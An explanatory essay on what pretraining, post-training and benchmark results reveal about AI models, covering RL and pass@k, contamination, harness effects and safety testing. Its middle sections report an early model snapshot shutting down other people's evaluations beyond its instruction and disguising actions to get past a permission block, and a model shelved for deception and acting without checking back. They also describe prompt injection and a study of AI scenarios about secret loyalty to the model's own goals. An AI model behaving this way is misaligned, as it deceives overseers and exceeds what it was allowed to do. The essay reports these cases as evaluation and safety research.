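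*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. On a test of 100 problems, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems on each attempt and no chance of solving the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the expected score rises from 8 to 54. With 64 attempts, the base model solves almost all of its 80 problems, but the trained model still solves only 60 because it can no longer solve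 some problems that the base model could.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, as one would expect if the base models could already produce them. Lucky guesses seem unlikely to fully explain the pattern, although a base model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests, and the team read some of the mathematical solutions and found valid reasoning. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

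Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported surprising evidence for this view in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, with rewards assigned at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a right one. Its score on 500 competition problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. The model can't have learned any mathematics from the random rewards, because they carry no information about it.

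Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short program as part of its reasoning, even when it can't run it, and it tends to get more problems right when it writes one. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with such programs from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards did little or nothing for Meta's Llama 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2, which lacked this habit. Another group later found that Qwen2.5 could complete many of the test problems from their opening words, a sign that the problems were in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards helped. Much of the 2025 research on reinforcement learning used Qwen models, so some of its findings may be specific to Qwen.

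The main reply is that these training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model beat its starting point at high values of k on many tasks, and solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains in range were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and small or absent on mathematics, where it was already strong.

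*ProRL* is good evidence that long training can extend what a model can do, but its training started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, not from a base model. Some of the puzzles also require answers in an unusual format, and a model that never produces the format will score zero no matter how many attempts it gets. Learning the format would look like a new ability.

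Results from 2026 support parts of both positions. Magic's larger model went from untrained to over 90% on a single attempt at AIME 2026 after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much computation as pretraining. At that point it solved every problem at least once in 16 attempts. It's hard to believe that so little training taught the model competition mathematics, and much easier to believe that pretraining had done so. (Magic found that some other companies' models had seen AIME problems, which is why it relied on its private test for comparisons.)

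Magic also reports that scores kept rising log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of training computation added about the same number of points, and Microsoft AI describes "long, log-linear performance improvement" in its own training. Microsoft kept AI-written reasoning out of its base model's training data, so its gains can't have come from bringing out worked solutions that the model had copied from another AI. But training could still raise single-attempt scores steadily by making rare successes common, so these results don't show what happens at high k.

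The distinction may matter less than the dispute suggests, at least for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of finishing is about one in a quadrillion. If training raises the chance for each step to 98%, the model finishes 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but someone sampling it would almost certainly never see it finish. Reinforcement learning couldn't start on that task, because there would be no successes to reward, but it could start on eight-step tasks, which the base model would complete about once in 256 attempts.

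A base model's pass@k is most useful for forecasting how the finished model will do on short problems. K2-V2 solved over 80% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 64 attempts before any post-training, which clearly made it a good candidate for reinforcement learning on mathematics. The same test would be of little help in predicting whether a model could learn to carry out a week of software work.

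### Why benchmark scores are hard to forecast

Labs would like to forecast scores even earlier, from the amount of computation they plan to use. They can forecast loss well this way, but benchmark scores much less well. One reason is the threshold effect, in which a small improvement in loss turns many wrong answers into right ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified another, which applies to multiple-choice tests.

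A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. In the earlier example about Earth's core, a small model gave "iron" a probability of 0.22 and "magma" 0.09, so it chose iron. A larger model might give iron 0.30 but also learn that magma often appears in text about Earth's interior, and give magma 0.33. It would then get the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer had improved.

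Schaeffer and colleagues tested how closely benchmark results follow the amount of training computation, using five families of small models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and a dozen or so well-known benchmarks. They calculated the correlation for each question at several stages between the raw probability of the right answer and the final score. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the raw probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

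Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to how confident the model was in each option. It was hardly more predictable, although it has no sharp threshold. So a smoother scoring rule isn't enough, and a good forecast would also have to predict how the probabilities for the wrong answers will change. Averaging helps because the ups and downs of individual questions partly cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer trends by combining dozens of benchmarks, and such averaging may be one reason Ivanov's fit to the ECI is so good.

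The study looked at base models answering multiple-choice questions, but the leading labs now care more about finished models doing long tasks. Its findings are therefore more useful for understanding why early forecasts failed than what limits forecasts today.

### Forecasting what post-training can reach

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest score a finished model can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation and good post-training, rather than predicting one model's score. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested over 2,000 more models.

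For each benchmark, they drew a line that 98% of models with similar computation fall below. They chose this over the best score at each level because single results can be flukes or errors. The line is an S-shaped curve:

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

C is the pretraining computation, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and b set its position and steepness. To test the curves as forecasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to one period, and checked it against the next.

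The table gives the attainable scores for a base model trained with 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than were used to train Trinity Large. The last column describes the leaderboard's scoring method.

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for newer models? | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70% | yes | probability of each option |
| GPQA | 42% | yes | probability of each option |
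| MUSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 54% | yes | probability of each option |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | yes | probability of each option |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% | mostly | written answer |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | no, newer models beat it | written answer |

On the first four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, more of the newer models than expected scored above the line, so the same amount of pretraining led to better results over time.

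Zhang and colleagues also compared the lines with the scores of base models. Base models were already close to the line on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A base model's own score therefore predicts the finished model's knowledge well but its mathematics poorly. Base models trained with more computation sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, whereas the attainable score rose consistently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation predicts a model's potential more reliably than the base model's accuracy does. Some of the consistency in the attainable score comes from the method, though, because the top edge of a large group of models is bound to look smoother than the scores of a handful of individual base models.

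The scoring methods listed in the table are another reason for caution. On the four stable benchmarks, the leaderboard scores the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, with no written reasoning, so the results leave out the main thing that reinforcement learning improved. Trinity Large Preview used only about 30% more pretraining computation than the models in the table and had light post-training, yet it scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, in Arcee's own tests. That score and the leaderboard's 42% come from different methods and aren't strictly comparable, but the 21-point gap makes it doubtful that 42% is a real limit for models of that size.

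The forecasts also improve only modestly when they account for the amount of computation. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues present the curves as a budgeting guide that researchers should refit as methods change, and note that a new kind of training recipe could raise attainable performance without more pretraining.

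## What do base-model results leave out about behaviour and risk?

Even a perfect forecast of a finished model's benchmark scores would leave out much of what a lab needs to know before release. Safety researchers distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A model that could fake test results convincingly may never do so unasked, while a weaker one may do it often and badly. Base-model scores measure capabilities, mostly on short questions without tools. They don't show how the model behaves when it has tools and hours to work, or when someone tries to get it to cause harm.

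### What the model tends to do

A base model has no settled character to test. It will write an honest assistant's lines in a help-desk transcript and a scheming computer's lines in a science-fiction story, and predicting text well requires both. If the next line of the story is a lie, a model gets a lower loss by giving that lie a higher probability.

Post-training gives the model one character in nearly every conversation. Kaplan's point that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning therefore applies to behaviour as well as ability. Suppose a lab trains two agents from the same base model, rewarding the first for every finished task and penalising the second for deleting files without permission. The first will probably be more reckless, even though both have the same pretraining loss.

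Propensities can also change a lot during post-training. Anthropic reported alarming behaviour from early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. One version, asked by a researcher to end a single evaluation, shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, the model tried to get past a permission block by disguising what it was doing. Anthropic says the most severe incidents came from earlier snapshots and that the final version behaved significantly better. The versions presumably shared a base model, so no test of that base could have shown this difference. Developers therefore test propensities at several points in post-training and again just before release.

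### What it can do with tools and time

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

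A base model's answers to questions about software flaws show whether it has some of the knowledge needed for an attack. Few-shot prompting can't test whether the model can notice that an attack has failed and try another, because that ability depends on reinforcement learning and on the harness. Labs therefore test for it after much of the post-training, with the tools attached.

The results still depend on the set-up, including how many attempts the model gets. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out the logic of a program without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's figures, the model solved 88% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. A real attacker can often try again, and in this test allowing up to three more attempts removed more than nine-tenths of the failures.

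The set-up can also change after release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An always-on agent has more chances to do damage than a chatbot, even if their parameters are identical.

### How it acts under pressure or misuse

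Base models have usually had little or no training in refusing requests. A base model given the opening of a fraudulent email will probably finish it. But it may produce a refusal if the prompt looks like a chatbot transcript, because the web now contains many of those. Neither result is much evidence of how the finished assistant will behave.

Some attacks don't make sense against a base model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read while working for someone else. To resist, the agent has to follow the user's instructions and treat the page or file only as information. A base model has not learned to distinguish the two, because it treats both as text to continue.

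Anthropic tests finished models for misuse and prompt injection. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 4.8 or better across a set of these tests, with the largest gains on prompt injection. Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website than through its programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation). The website's system prompt includes safety rules, which Anthropic found also helped Mythos 5.1. Part of a product's safety therefore comes from text that the developer adds after training, and a test of the model alone would miss it.

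### Which version do developers test?

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through its broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without harmlessness training or safeguards, and the final release candidate. Testing early snapshots can reveal problems while there is still time to fix them. It also matters because staff start using a model before customers do. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February, after an alignment review, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

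Testers use the helpful-only versions to measure capability. If a fully trained model refuses to plan a cyberattack, they don't learn whether it could have planned one. That matters because users sometimes get around refusals, and someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

The Opus 5 card shows why both versions should be tested. In a test of running political influence campaigns, the helpful-only version was far from able to run one on its own, and the fully trained version refused. Anthropic therefore had two reasons not to worry much about this use. If a later model's helpful-only version can run a campaign, Anthropic will have only refusals and other safeguards to rely on.

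OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. As noze notes, the model's highest cybersecurity scores came from a version that customers can't use and that lacks the released product's safeguards. These scores are a reasonable estimate of what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, but they overstate what an ordinary customer can do.

The release candidate is the closest match to what customers will get, so developers use it to check refusals and general behaviour, but the match isn't always exact. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which runs the same model with more computation in parallel. The company considered the results for the ordinary reasoning setting a strong proxy. That may have been reasonable, but a setting that solves harder problems could also be better at harmful tasks.

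A developer can also release one model at two levels of risk. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, without the relevant safeguards. A rule based on pretraining loss alone would have treated the two alike, because they are the same model and so have the same loss. It would also have treated them like Mythos Preview, which has the same loss but which Anthropic had decided not to make generally available because its capabilities had increased so much.

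### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's early September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. OpenAI planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

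On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

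No pretraining figure would have shown this, because a model can predict code equally well whether or not it later lies to the people testing it. The two models were only weeks apart, so GPT-6.1 Astra may well have used the same base model as GPT-6 Astra, in which case their losses were identical. If it had a new base with a lower loss, that would have looked like good news.

An ordinary capability test of the finished model might also have missed the problem. An agent that carries on without asking will often finish more tasks than one that stops to check, so a test that counts only finished tasks can give a higher score to the behaviour that worried OpenAI. The company had to look at how the model did its work. It had updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September, six days before the announcement, though the timing may be a coincidence.

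### How pretraining data shapes later behaviour

None of this means that pretraining has no effect on behaviour. Web text contains a great deal about AI, including films about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which differed only in what their training data contained about AI:

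- The first had ordinary web text, 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training.
- The second had the same amount of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- The third had the ordinary text plus AI-written documents about AI systems that misbehave, making up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth had the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

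The added documents took many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots.

The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The added documents covered situations like those in the article-based scenarios, while the textbook-based scenarios tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

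| Training data about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models that scored 45% and 51% may have had little preference. But filtering clearly lowered the score, which suggests that ordinary web text has some bad influence.

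Tice and colleagues next gave all four models identical post-training, on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, but the difference remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose earlier training included good examples.

The intervention lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. The paper calls this minimal, which seems like an understatement for the version that had good examples throughout training, since its scores on easy science questions and on everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points. Adding the examples only near the end of training avoided most of the loss on science.

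The models were small and answered two-option questions. Choosing the honest option is much easier than behaving honestly throughout a long task. Their post-training also left out the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier models now receive. A lab could undo the benefit by rewarding an agent for finishing tasks regardless of how it does so.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

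The team had a language model list key terms from a collection of papers on risky biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the mid-training documents. A looser version used a second program to keep harmless documents in mid-training, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text.

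The usual benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. That is close to 50%, the score the team had set as showing that the unfiltered model knew enough for the experiment. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran another test that scored the text of each option separately, so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

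The models trained on the filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the models trained on filtered data.

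But filtering didn't help when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. A base model that fails a closed-book test may therefore still be dangerous with a search tool. The added danger may be modest if a person could find and understand the same page unaided, but it grows if the model can combine many pages into a plan. One post-training safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked these open-book answers. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

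### What tests of a base model can detect early

A lab could run tests like these as soon as pretraining ends. A closed-book test can show whether a filter worked, and the result should remain fairly reliable unless someone later trains the model on large amounts of the filtered-out material. If the filter failed, the lab would learn this before it published any weights or paid for post-training.

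The scenarios about AI behaviour could also give the lab an early warning. The lab might not have to repeat the whole training run, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as many added tokens throughout training.

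The early results are less reliable as a forecast of behaviour. The base model trained on text about misbehaving AI did worst on the article questions, but after identical post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. A lab choosing between those two by their base-model scores would therefore have picked the one that did worse after post-training. The team suggests that a model may need to learn what bad behaviour looks like before post-training can discourage it effectively.

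Lower loss may be an early warning that a model's written reasoning will be less informative to the people overseeing it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence in December that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning.

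## Why do developers' scores differ from independent measurements?

When a developer and an outsider run the same test and score it the same way, their results are often close. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave scores on two AI agent tests that Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, also ran. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests technical jobs on a computer's command line, and AutomationBench tests office work across simulated business programs.

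| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis | AutomationBench, OpenAI | AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | 26.9% | 28.3% |

Artificial Analysis scored Astra slightly higher than OpenAI did. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, so even the largest gap in the table comes to fewer than three tasks.

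But Artificial Analysis's headline figure for Astra on AutomationBench is 68.5%. That figure includes partial credit for each objective the model completes, while the 41.6% counts only jobs in which the model completed every objective without breaking a rule. The 27-point gap between OpenAI's 41.4% and the 68.5% comes almost entirely from this difference in scoring, much as in the MMLU dispute of 2023. Other gaps have causes that are less innocent or harder to spot.

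### Contamination

A model's training data may include test questions or close copies of them. This contamination makes a developer's score differ from an outsider's when the outsider uses questions that the model can't have seen. An outsider who runs the same public test will get the same inflated result.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for stretches of text that also appear in the test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these searches miss. The study used Ai2's Olmo 3 because that model's training data is public. The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data for passages close in meaning to test questions, and had a language model judge whether the closest matches posed the same problem.

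Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, had at least one match that asked for the same thing in different words. The team then tried the filters that developers had described for models including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Ai2 had reported results on that test and has since fixed the error.

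Spiesberger and colleagues tested how such copies affect scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. It did not improve on a similar test made of detective stories, although its accuracy on that test was near chance before the fine-tuning. In a more realistic trial, reworded questions made up only four in 10,000 training examples, the team's estimate of the rate in real data. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

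The 100% figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One of the exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain many such functions. It is debatable whether a model that learned from them has seen the test or has just learned to program. The team also found no copies of MuSR questions in the data they searched, so the rise of 10 to 11 points shows how much contamination could raise a score but doesn't mean that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was inflated.

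The usual remedy for contamination is to test models on new questions. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws might have affected results on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. It built a new version from 20 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, dating from June to August 2026. Astra's knowledge ends in April, before any of these flaws. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on the new one, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new test may be harder. OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires.

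### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score by training on the same kind of task, without using any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and say it is not malpractice. If a lab adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to its pretraining data, its model will have trained on more examples of MMLU's format than a model trained only on web pages, even if none of the questions come from MMLU.

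In a study first released in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observed that newer base models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. They fine-tuned all the models on the same task data and tested them again. Most of the newer models' lead disappeared, and old and new models then followed the same scaling law. Scores also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so some of the apparent jumps in ability at large scale had come from small models' unfamiliarity with the task.

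Patel and Han found that better data had made pretraining 12 times as efficient, but they measured this using multiple-choice benchmarks. If newer text collections contain more quizzes and worked exercises, part of that gain may come from practice on similar questions.

Some researchers deliberately choose pretraining data that resembles benchmark examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a small classifier to score the rest of the collection. Even the most similar documents scored only about 0.5 on a scale where identical texts score 1. A search for copied text would therefore not flag data like this, even though the developer chose it to suit the tests.

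Later studies adopted the remedy of giving every model the same practice before testing, and found that this made rankings more consistent across benchmarks. A weakness of this method is that scores depend on the choice of practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small model's score on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four collections of worked solutions supplied the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune it.

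Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which the model uses to learn the format. The model then answers each test question many times without seeing the correct answer, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer it gives most often. They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on versions of it that other groups had trained to reason. Those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points in the published results, but the gap almost vanished after all the models had practised this way. Models trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which fits the earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that learning from a stronger model can extend what a model can do.

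Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning actually reflect greater familiarity. That may be too strong, because the practice they gave the base model was reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, much the same kind of training that the models it caught up with had received. Qwen2.5 is also a poor test case, since its training data probably included many of the problems and it improves even when its rewards are random. However, Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern in Llama models.

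### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness can shift a score more than switching to a new model does. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, are an unusually well documented case. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

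OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra came out. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's July post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed this to two features of the software. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

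OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on games it keeps off the internet. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting old material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

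| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
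| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

With the standard harness, the model oddly did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts its working into its visible notes, which that harness keeps. This explanation would fit OpenAI's complaint, but ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

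OpenAI announced a score of 99.9%, the best of the six adapter results, consistent with its stated practice of reporting the highest score at any effort level. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%. That matches the score at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably replaced that run's score with one from another run.

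Both 62.7% and 99.9% are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models through the same plain interface and to test whether a model can select what is worth remembering without help. The Provider Adapter result is a better guide to what a software developer could get from Astra, since any OpenAI customer can use the same features. ARC Prize now publishes both results under separate labels.

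OpenAI's table misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, implying a rise of 92 points. A footnote mentioned Astra's harness, but not that Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings for both, it rose by about 62 points, from 38.3% to 99.9%, though this comparison is rougher because Sol's score comes from the public games. Astra was a large improvement by any of these measures.

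Scores also depend on whether a harness is general or built for the test. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that in one case Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a handmade harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A high score of that kind mostly reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness.

Limits on run length can have a similar effect. Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's new ExploitBench set in runs limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits.

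### Choosing the tests and the rivals

Artificial Analysis's first assessment of Astra was much less positive than OpenAI's. On launch day, Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests. This was the same as Sol's score and five points below Claude Fable 5.1's. According to TNW, Astra had improved on long office projects and gave false answers less often, but had got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

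The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, in which Astra was four points ahead of Sol. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond, where the leading models all score above 90%, added harder tests of office projects and professional documents, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Another version followed within days. By 9 September, Astra was level with Fable 5.1 on 53, six points ahead of Sol (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

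The second revision replaced the banking test, on which Astra had done worse than Sol, with AutomationBench, on which Astra did better. It also added the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index. Astra beat Sol by 19 points on that test, which accounts for about two of the six points.

Artificial Analysis says it had been preparing the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during recent launches. The revision was reasonable, because a tie on tests that have become too easy is weak evidence that two models are equally good. But changing the tests turned a tie into a clear lead in less than a week. In November, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 57 after further changes, so an index score means little without its version number.

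Developers choose which competitors to include in their comparisons, as well as which tests. OpenAI's launch table has no score for Fable 5.1, the strongest competitor, in 23 of its 40 rows. Some gaps have a good reason, such as Fable's refusal to answer most questions on three biology and chemistry tests. Others are convenient for OpenAI. For example, the table has no score for Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, where TNW reports that Fable led Astra 70 to 67. But OpenAI did include some tests on which Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored eight points below Fable 5.1.

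Refusals also complicate independent testing. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 professional tasks for the research firm SemiAnalysis. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. They also published a ranking that excluded cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, where safeguards sometimes block the models, and gave partial credit for incomplete work. They consider either ranking defensible, since refusals make a model less useful but not less capable.

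### Testing a different version

In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. An experimental version tuned for conversation earned this ranking, but developers couldn't download it. The version released for download later placed 32nd. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, but Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

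OpenAI had a milder case in the same month. In December 2024, it had announced that o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power.

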